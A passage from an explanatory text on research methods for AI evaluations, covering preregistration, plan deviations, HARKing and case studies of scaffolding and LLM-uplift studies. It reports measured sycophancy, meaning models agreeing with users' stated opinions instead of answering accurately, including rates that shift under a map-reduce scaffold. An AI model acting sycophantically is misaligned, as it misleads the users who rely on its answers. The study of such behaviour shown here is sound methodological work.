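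### Deviations from the plan

Sometimes a researcher should depart from her plan. Priest's registered method for calculating certain intervals contained a mistake that made them too narrow. The paper uses corrected intervals in the text and prints the registered ones in an appendix, and the conclusions are the same with either set. Peikert and colleagues consider a plan that doesn't specify how to handle missing data. If some data are missing, the researcher has to decide how to handle them before she can do the analysis. Peikert and colleagues recommend choosing an obvious default if there is one, and otherwise showing the result under each reasonable option.

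A log for the sycophancy study could look like this:

| Plan | What she did | Results she had seen | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score all 800 items | Left out 12 claims that turned out to be true | None | 5.0 pp with them, 4.9 pp without |
| Three retries after an error | Five retries during an outage | None | With three, nine items would be missing |
| One judge | Added a second judge after a colleague questioned the first | All | 5.0 pp with the first, 4.1 pp with the second |

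The third column matters most. If she removes the 12 true claims before seeing any scores, she can't be choosing them for their effect on her result. She made the third change after seeing the result, so the first judge's figure remains the main one.

### What an internal plan proves to an outsider

Cárdenas Piepereit froze the plan with SHA-256, a standard way of calculating a short code, called a hash, from a file. Changing a single character changes the hash, so anyone with the old hash can check that the plan is still the same. But the hash doesn't show when the plan was written. If an author publishes the hash only with the paper, she could have written the plan and calculated the hash the night before.

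Version control adds dates, but by default they come from the author's computer, and she can set them to any value. She can also rewrite the history before making it public. A detailed chronology like Priest's is still useful, because it is laborious to fake and others can check it for contradictions. But without an independent record of when the files became public, readers have to trust the author about the times.

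| Form of the plan | Independent proof of its date | Proof that nobody ran the test earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Hash published with the paper | No | No |
| Version history published with the paper | No | No |
| Hash published on an independent site before the run | Yes | No |
| Full plan in a public registry before the run | Yes | No |
| Full plan in a public registry, for items that do not exist yet | Yes | Yes, for those items |

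In the third form, the hash hides the plan's content, so a researcher could publish hashes of ten different plans and later reveal only the one that succeeded. A public registry prevents this if every entry eventually becomes readable, because others can then see how many plans she registered.

An internal plan is still worth writing because it stops a researcher from misremembering what she predicted, and colleagues who saw it before the run can vouch for it. To convince strangers as well, she can take a few minutes to upload the same document to a public registry before the colleague opens the sealed items.

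## What may be claimed from an explanation found after the results?

A registered plan can contain only the ideas a researcher had before the run. Suppose her 800 items show the 5 pp reduction she predicted. She then reads the responses and has four new ideas:

| New idea | Example | What the 800 items can show |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The instruction also makes the model name its sources more often | How often it did so in this run |
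| Subgroup | The instruction works best on medical claims | How large the reduction was on these medical claims, probably an overestimate |
| Mechanism | The instruction works because the model checks the claim before it answers | Whether the responses contain more checking, but not whether checking reduced sycophancy |
| Account of the test | The judge counts polite agreement as disagreement | Whether the judge made this mistake, and how often |

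A new outcome or subgroup doesn't change the main result, but it adds a finding with an unknown error rate. It is also easy to claim too much from a subgroup. Suppose 100 of her items are medical and show a reduction of 12 pp, while the other 700 show 4 pp. The medical result is 2.4 standard errors above zero. But to conclude that the intervention works best on medical claims, she would have to rely on the 8 pp difference between the groups. That difference has a standard error of 5.3 pp, so it is only 1.5 standard errors above zero, before any allowance for the other topics she looked at.

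A new mechanism explains the main result without changing it. If the model doesn't check anything, the 5 pp reduction still stands.

A new account of the test can be far more damaging, because it can overturn a result she registered and tested correctly. If the judge mislabelled 40 polite agreements, all in responses with the instruction, the whole reduction disappears. She can establish this without new items by rereading the 40 responses and finding the mistake in each one.

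### Late ideas presented as early ones

It is normal for researchers to think of an explanation after seeing the results, but it becomes a problem when they hide that they did. Kerr coined the term HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known", and *HARKing* (1998) defines it as presenting a hypothesis based on the results as though it came before them. FORRT's glossary entry *HARKing* gives the example of a researcher who finds an effect in one subgroup and then writes an introduction that predicts it. The sycophancy researcher would be doing the same if she opened her paper with reasons to expect an effect on medical claims.

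In *The Costs of HARKing*, Rubin (2022) distinguishes three practices: constructing a hypothesis after seeing the results, retrieving one verbatim from earlier literature, and suppressing one that the researcher held beforehand. Rubin had concluded in earlier work that undisclosed construction is never acceptable, that retrieval always is, and that suppression is acceptable only if the study tested the hypothesis poorly and the conclusions don't depend on it.

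### Does it matter when she had the idea?

One view is that the timing of an explanation matters in itself. Unlike a prediction, an explanation that a researcher built to fit the results can't fail on those results. Counting them as support for the explanation would mean using them twice.

Rubin agrees that nobody should use a result twice but denies that forming a hypothesis after the results requires this. In Rubin's example, a study finds that students who ate an apple every day were in a better mood. The researcher then searches the literature and learns that vitamin C improves mood and that apples contain it. A reader can judge from this literature how plausible the hypothesis is, without considering the new result, and then use the result to revise that judgement, regardless of when the researcher thought of the hypothesis.

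On this second view, the severity of the test is what matters. The philosopher Mayo calls a test severe if a false hypothesis would probably have failed it.

A calculation shows where the two views differ. Suppose a topic with a true effect gives a significant result 80% of the time, and a topic without one does so 2.5% of the time. A significant result then multiplies the odds of a true effect by 0.80/0.025 = 32. If effects on single topics are rare, and a reader gives the medical topic a 2% chance of a true effect before seeing the result, the result raises that chance to about 40%. If the reader came to believe from the introduction that the chance was 30%, the result raises it to about 93%.

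Rubin's argument works if the 30% is justified, as it may be if, for example, earlier research really does single out medicine. But if the researcher could have written an equally persuasive introduction for history or sport, her reasons don't favor medicine over other subjects, and the reader should have started at 2%.

Kerr doubted that anyone can reconstruct an unbiased starting estimate once they know the result. Rubin replies that scientists have to give reasons that others can check, so bias can't secretly affect a public estimate. This reply is too optimistic, because a reader can check every paper the researcher cites in support of the medical hypothesis but can't see the papers she would have cited if the effect had appeared in history.

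The timing of an explanation is evidence about the researcher's reasons, not about the instruction. If she wrote her reasons down before the run, she can't have fitted them to the results. If she didn't, she can test them by telling a colleague that the effect appeared on historical claims rather than medical ones and asking why. If the colleague thinks of a good explanation within five minutes, her medical one deserves little weight.

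### A study whose explanation changed

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) registered predictions, saw several fail, and came to think that part of the main result might come from the test itself. The study tested whether scaffolds change how safely a model answers. Gringras gave six models 2,617 items from four benchmarks, covering social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), refusals (XSTest and OR-Bench) and sycophancy. All but the refusal items were multiple-choice.

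Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. ReAct lets the model reason in steps and use simple tools. The multi-agent scaffold has a critic review the first answer. Map-reduce splits the question into sub-questions, sends each to a separate model call (a worker), and has a final call combine the answers.

After exclusions, Gringras analysed 60,112 responses. Of these, 75.9% were safe with direct questions, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% with map-reduce. The drops of 0.8 percentage points under ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold passed a registered equivalence test with a margin of 2 points. The drop under map-reduce was 7.3 points, with a 95% interval from 6.4 to 8.1.

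The more specific predictions did less well:

| Registered prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| The multi-agent scaffold reduces sycophancy | Held, by 2.1 pp |
| Scaffolds make models answer "unknown" more often when a bias question is ambiguous | Held for the multi-agent scaffold but not for ReAct, so not confirmed |
| The multi-agent scaffold makes models refuse more harmless requests | 32.0% against 30.9%, not significant |
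| Scaffolds leave TruthfulQA scores unchanged | Failed, with a fall from 83.5% to 64.2% under map-reduce |
| Safety falls as scaffolds become more complex | Significant trend, but almost all of the fall came at map-reduce |

The last row shows that a registered test can reach significance even when the results don't fit the idea behind it. Gringras expected a gradual decline, but one of the three scaffolds was enough to make the trend significant, and Gringras reports that the pattern looks more like a step.

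In the second row, the critic made models answer "unknown" more often when that was correct, but also when the passage contained the answer. Accuracy on those clear questions fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. The registered outcome alone would have shown a small improvement.

### The missing answer options

Gringras then looked at what the workers in the map-reduce scaffold received. Half of the 150 questions in this check contained recognisable answer options when they entered the scaffold. The options appeared in none of the first worker's 150 prompts, 3 of the second worker's 148 and 5 of the third worker's 125, and were supplied again only in the final call.

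This is a fact about the software, and it needs no significance test. The claim that the missing options caused the loss of safety is a different matter, because map-reduce changes much else about how a model answers. To test it, Gringras put the options back into every worker's prompt and ran 200 of the bias and misconception questions on five models. The table shows how many responses were safe or correct:

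| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Across all five models, the options recovered 103 of the 173 lost responses, or about 60%. This was a good test because the explanation could have failed it, and for Llama 4 it did. But the test doesn't isolate the effect of the options, because the new prompt also told the workers to consider them, and that instruction may have helped by itself.

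A separate study of question format counts against the explanation that models simply do worse without answer options. Five models answered 220 items both as multiple-choice and as open-ended questions. Their open-ended scores were higher by 5.7 pp on TruthfulQA and 4.8 pp on BBQ, the two benchmarks on which map-reduce did the most harm. A narrower explanation may still hold, in which the workers give open-ended answers that the final call then matches poorly to the options, but nobody has tested it yet.

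In the format study, software extracted the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so a lenient judge could have produced the higher open-ended scores. As a check, Gringras included factual questions, and scores on them differed by only 1 pp between formats. With only ten such questions, however, the 95% interval runs from −16 to +15 pp, so the check could miss a judge that was lenient by 10 pp. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, were 9.2 pp lower in open-ended form, which is evidence that the judge was not lenient everywhere. But each benchmark had its own scoring instructions, so the judge could still have been lenient on some.

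### Questions that measured something else

Gringras had registered 500 of the factual questions in that check as the sycophancy test, then realised that they ask about things like whether the model uses a self-attention mechanism. A wrong answer to such a question is a mistake rather than sycophancy. In an addendum, Gringras registered a replacement set in which users state an opinion and ask for the model's, and kept the old questions as a control unrelated to safety.

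Replacing them was right, as reading the questions makes clear. The status of the control is less clear. The paper lists it as preregistered, and Gringras did register the questions, the models and the scaffolds. But the questions had a different purpose in the registration, so the absence of a significant loss on them can't count as a successful early prediction. Individual answers also changed much more than the average did. Under map-reduce, 30.9% of the answers switched between right and wrong, while the net change was −0.8 pp.

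The new questions produced the study's most striking result on sycophancy. Under map-reduce, the share of non-sycophantic responses fell by 16.8 percentage points for Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 for Llama 4, while the average over five models barely changed.

Gringras looked for a mechanism after seeing the results and found a candidate. When the sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, 74.6% of the final answers were sycophantic, compared with 60.3% when they didn't. Models that passed on such details more often also tended to become more sycophantic under map-reduce. The paper gives a p-value of 0.037 for this correlation, but it comes from an approximation that is poor for only five models. Ten of the 120 ways to order five models give a correlation at least this strong in either direction, so the exact p-value is 0.083.

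Gringras calls the analysis exploratory and makes no causal claim. One could test for a causal effect directly by removing the personal details from the sub-questions and checking whether sycophancy falls.

### Reused items

A second registered phase tested whether the wording of a review instruction matters more than the number of steps. Six models answered 300 BBQ and 300 TruthfulQA items under increasingly strong review instructions. The strongest instruction to look for bias lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 to 22.0 percentage points. The strongest instruction to look for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA accuracy in all six, by 0.4 to 18.7 points.

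The protocol called for items outside the main data set, but all 600 were already in it. Gringras also skipped the registered tests and counted responses that the protocol excluded, and so presents the results as descriptive.

Reusing the 600 items weakens some claims more than others. The stronger instructions were new, so the main run couldn't have revealed their effects on these items. But any oddities of the items affect both phases, and the second phase can't show that the pattern extends to other questions. If the six models were independent, all six would show an effect in the predicted direction by chance only 1.6% of the time. The true figure is higher because they answered the same questions.

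### Errors with convincing explanations

Two bugs turned up when Gringras tested ready-made agent frameworks. One affected a comparison in which two frameworks differed by 48 percentage points on the factual questions. The scoring software searched each response for a single capital letter, so when a response began "I can determine that", it recorded "I" as the answer. This affected only the framework that wrote long responses, since the other answered with single letters. Fixing the bug reduced the gap to 15 points.

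In another test, the software left the answer options out of the prompt for the bias questions, and no model ever chose "unknown". The result looked like a large increase in bias.

Gringras notes that both results had plausible explanations. A researcher who saw a 48-percentage-point gap could easily have written a paragraph on how one framework disrupts the model's memory for facts. A specification curve gave no warning of the bug behind that gap, and Gringras found both bugs by reading the raw prompts and responses. Somebody should therefore read the prompts and responses before researchers offer an explanation they found after the results.

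Scoring refusals caused similar trouble. An earlier version of the paper classified refusals by keywords, although the plan called for a language model as judge. When Gringras returned to the planned method, four of five exploratory findings turned out to be false, reversed or overstated. For example, the keyword method found leaked information in 160 of 407 intermediate calls, but the judge found it in 18.

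The plan helped here because it gave a reason, independent of the results, to prefer one method. It doesn't show that the judge is accurate. A second model agreed with the judge on about 95% of the labels in one check, while a third agreed only moderately with the judge in a smaller check.

### From February to October

Gringras first presented the study to a wide audience in February 2026, in *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The paper's version of 1 October differs from it in several places:

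| | February | October | Reason in the October text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss under map-reduce | 7.3 pp | 7.3 pp | |
| Format gap, sycophancy | 19.6 pp | 19.6 pp | |
| Format gap, BBQ | 16.2 pp | 4.8 pp | None |
| Non-sycophantic responses to direct questions | 29.2% | 33.8% | Another model had produced the Gemini responses |
| Reliability of a combined safety score | 0.000 | 0.251 | Exclusion of faulty records |
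| Status of the format study | Confirmatory | Exploratory, with the design frozen before the data | It followed from the main results |

The six sycophancy rates in the February post average 29.2%. Without Gemini's 6.0%, they average 33.9%, which matches the new reported rate apart from rounding.

The BBQ gap is harder to understand. The open-ended score is 99.2% in both versions, so the gap comes entirely from the multiple-choice score, which rose from 83.0% to 94.3%, a net change of 68 answers out of 600.

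A correction to one model can't explain the change between February and October. In February, the five models averaged 83.0% and were within 8.4 pp of each other, so none of them could have reached 90%. In October, all of them scored 90% or more. Every model's score therefore rose, and readers of the paper can't tell why. The post's headline range of 5 to 20 pp is still roughly right, but only because the BBQ gap moved from near the top of the range to the bottom.

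Reliability here means how much the models' average scores reflect lasting differences between them. A reliability of 1 would mean that other benchmarks and scaffolds would rank the models the same way, and 0 would mean that a model's average score gives no information about the model. Gringras still gets 0.00 from the data before the exclusions, so the exclusions explain the change.

The February post concluded that no combined score has any reliability and that separate reporting is "a mathematical necessity", even though the 95% interval reached 0.752 at the time. The interval now runs from 0.000 to 0.879, and Gringras concludes only that nobody should base a decision to release a model on such a score, advice that still holds because it depends only on the uncertainty.

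The evidence does not support the claim that the format study was confirmatory. According to the February post, the study specified 18 tests that could have proved the explanation wrong, and none did. The October paper describes 18 checks and gives no overall verdict. Seven concern whether the software ran correctly, and one uses data from a different part of the study. Opus 4.6 carried out five others, and no human independently reviewed its judgements. No independent record shows that the criteria for the scoring audit came before the samples.

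That missing record justifies the new label better than the reason given in the table. Most confirmatory runs follow from something a researcher noticed earlier. If Gringras had also fixed the decision rules in a dated document and used new items, the format study could have been confirmatory even though it grew out of an earlier observation.

The loss under map-reduce is the firmest result. It is still 5.6 pp when Opus 4.6, which Gringras used to build much of the software, is excluded, and it is significant in all 18 specifications of the main specification curve. The explanation for it has become weaker. In February, Gringras wrote that the scaffold finding "was actually a format finding", partly because scaffolds made no difference within either format. But the scaffold in that comparison gave every worker the complete question, which removed the step suspected of causing the loss. The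 October paper says the data can't show how much of the loss comes from format and how much from reasoning.

### A null trial with a positive second analysis

Gringras could test a late explanation within weeks, but Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) could not do so in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In their trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus. A random half could use language models as well as the internet.

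The registered main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with both a large benefit and considerable harm.

Success was much rarer than the planners had assumed. They had expected rates of 40.4% and 18.8%, partly because pilot testing had made the tasks look easier. Hong and colleagues therefore added an analysis after seeing the results, pooling all five tasks in a hierarchical Bayesian model. They estimated that language models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit.

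The paper labels this analysis as post hoc in the abstract and explains why it was done, so it isn't HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known). The reason is good, since nine successes can't support much of a conclusion. But pooling answers a different question, because a tool might help people with single tasks without helping them finish the whole sequence.

Some of the paper's wording is stronger than its evidence. The abstract says that the models "were associated with a modest performance benefit", but the analysis gives about a one in seven chance that there was no benefit. The discussion says that access to the models improved performance in cell culture. In the full sample, 68.8% succeeded with language models and 55.3% without, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.059). It was significant only among people who attended nearly every session (p = 0.025), and a Bonferroni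 correction for the four single tasks would raise that p-value to 0.10.

Hong and colleagues also made a harmless change to an outcome after the study. They lowered the amount of virus that counted as success in one task before they knew who had used language models, so they couldn't have picked a threshold to favour either group.

A new trial could settle the matter, but it would be expensive. If language models multiplied the 6.6% completion rate for the core tasks by 1.4, a trial would need about 1,600 people per group for 80% power. When nobody can afford that, a clearly labelled late analysis may be the best evidence available for years. The sycophancy researcher, however, can afford to run a new test.

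### What a late explanation needs

Suppose she believes that her instruction works because the model checks the claim before answering. She needs a prediction that would probably fail if she were wrong. "Responses with the instruction contain more checking" is a poor choice, because it may well be true even if the checking does nothing. A better one is that the reduction will shrink to almost nothing when the model has to answer in one word and has no room to check. (This requires a model that doesn't reason out of sight first.)

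Her prediction compares two effects, so it needs more data than the original claim. If the two effects vary independently, the variance of their difference is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. To detect a fall from 5 pp to zero with 80% power, she needs

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 0.5}{0.05^2}\approx 1{,}570$$

items, each with four responses. If checking explains only half of the reduction, she needs about 6,300.

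The same approach would make the explanation for map-reduce more precise. On new questions, Gringras could give the workers the options without the sentence about considering them, the sentence without the options, both, or neither. If the options matter, adding them should help whether or not the workers also get the sentence.

Any such test should use only new items. A fair test of whether medicine differs from other topics by 5 percentage points needs about 1,570 medical items and as many on other topics.

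A researcher may decide, after seeing her results, that the judge scored some outputs wrongly. She can show this without new data by pointing to the mistakes. But if she then picks a new judge after seeing how each one changes her result, the rescored effect is exploratory, and she has to run new items to confirm it.

Until she has done so, her wording has to show how she came by each claim, in the abstract as well as in the methods:

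| What she has | What she can write |
|---|---|
| A subgroup from the first run | "The reduction was 12 pp on medical claims and 4 pp on others. We noticed this after the run, when we compared nine topics." |
| The same difference in a planned run on new items | "After noticing a larger reduction on medical claims, we predicted it for new items and found it again." |
| A mechanism without a test | "The model may be checking claims before it answers. We have not tested this." |
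| A mechanism whose prediction failed | "We expected the reduction to disappear in one-word answers. It did not, so checking is unlikely to be the main reason." |
| A fault in the judge | "The judge counted 40 polite agreements as disagreements. After correction, this run shows no reduction." |
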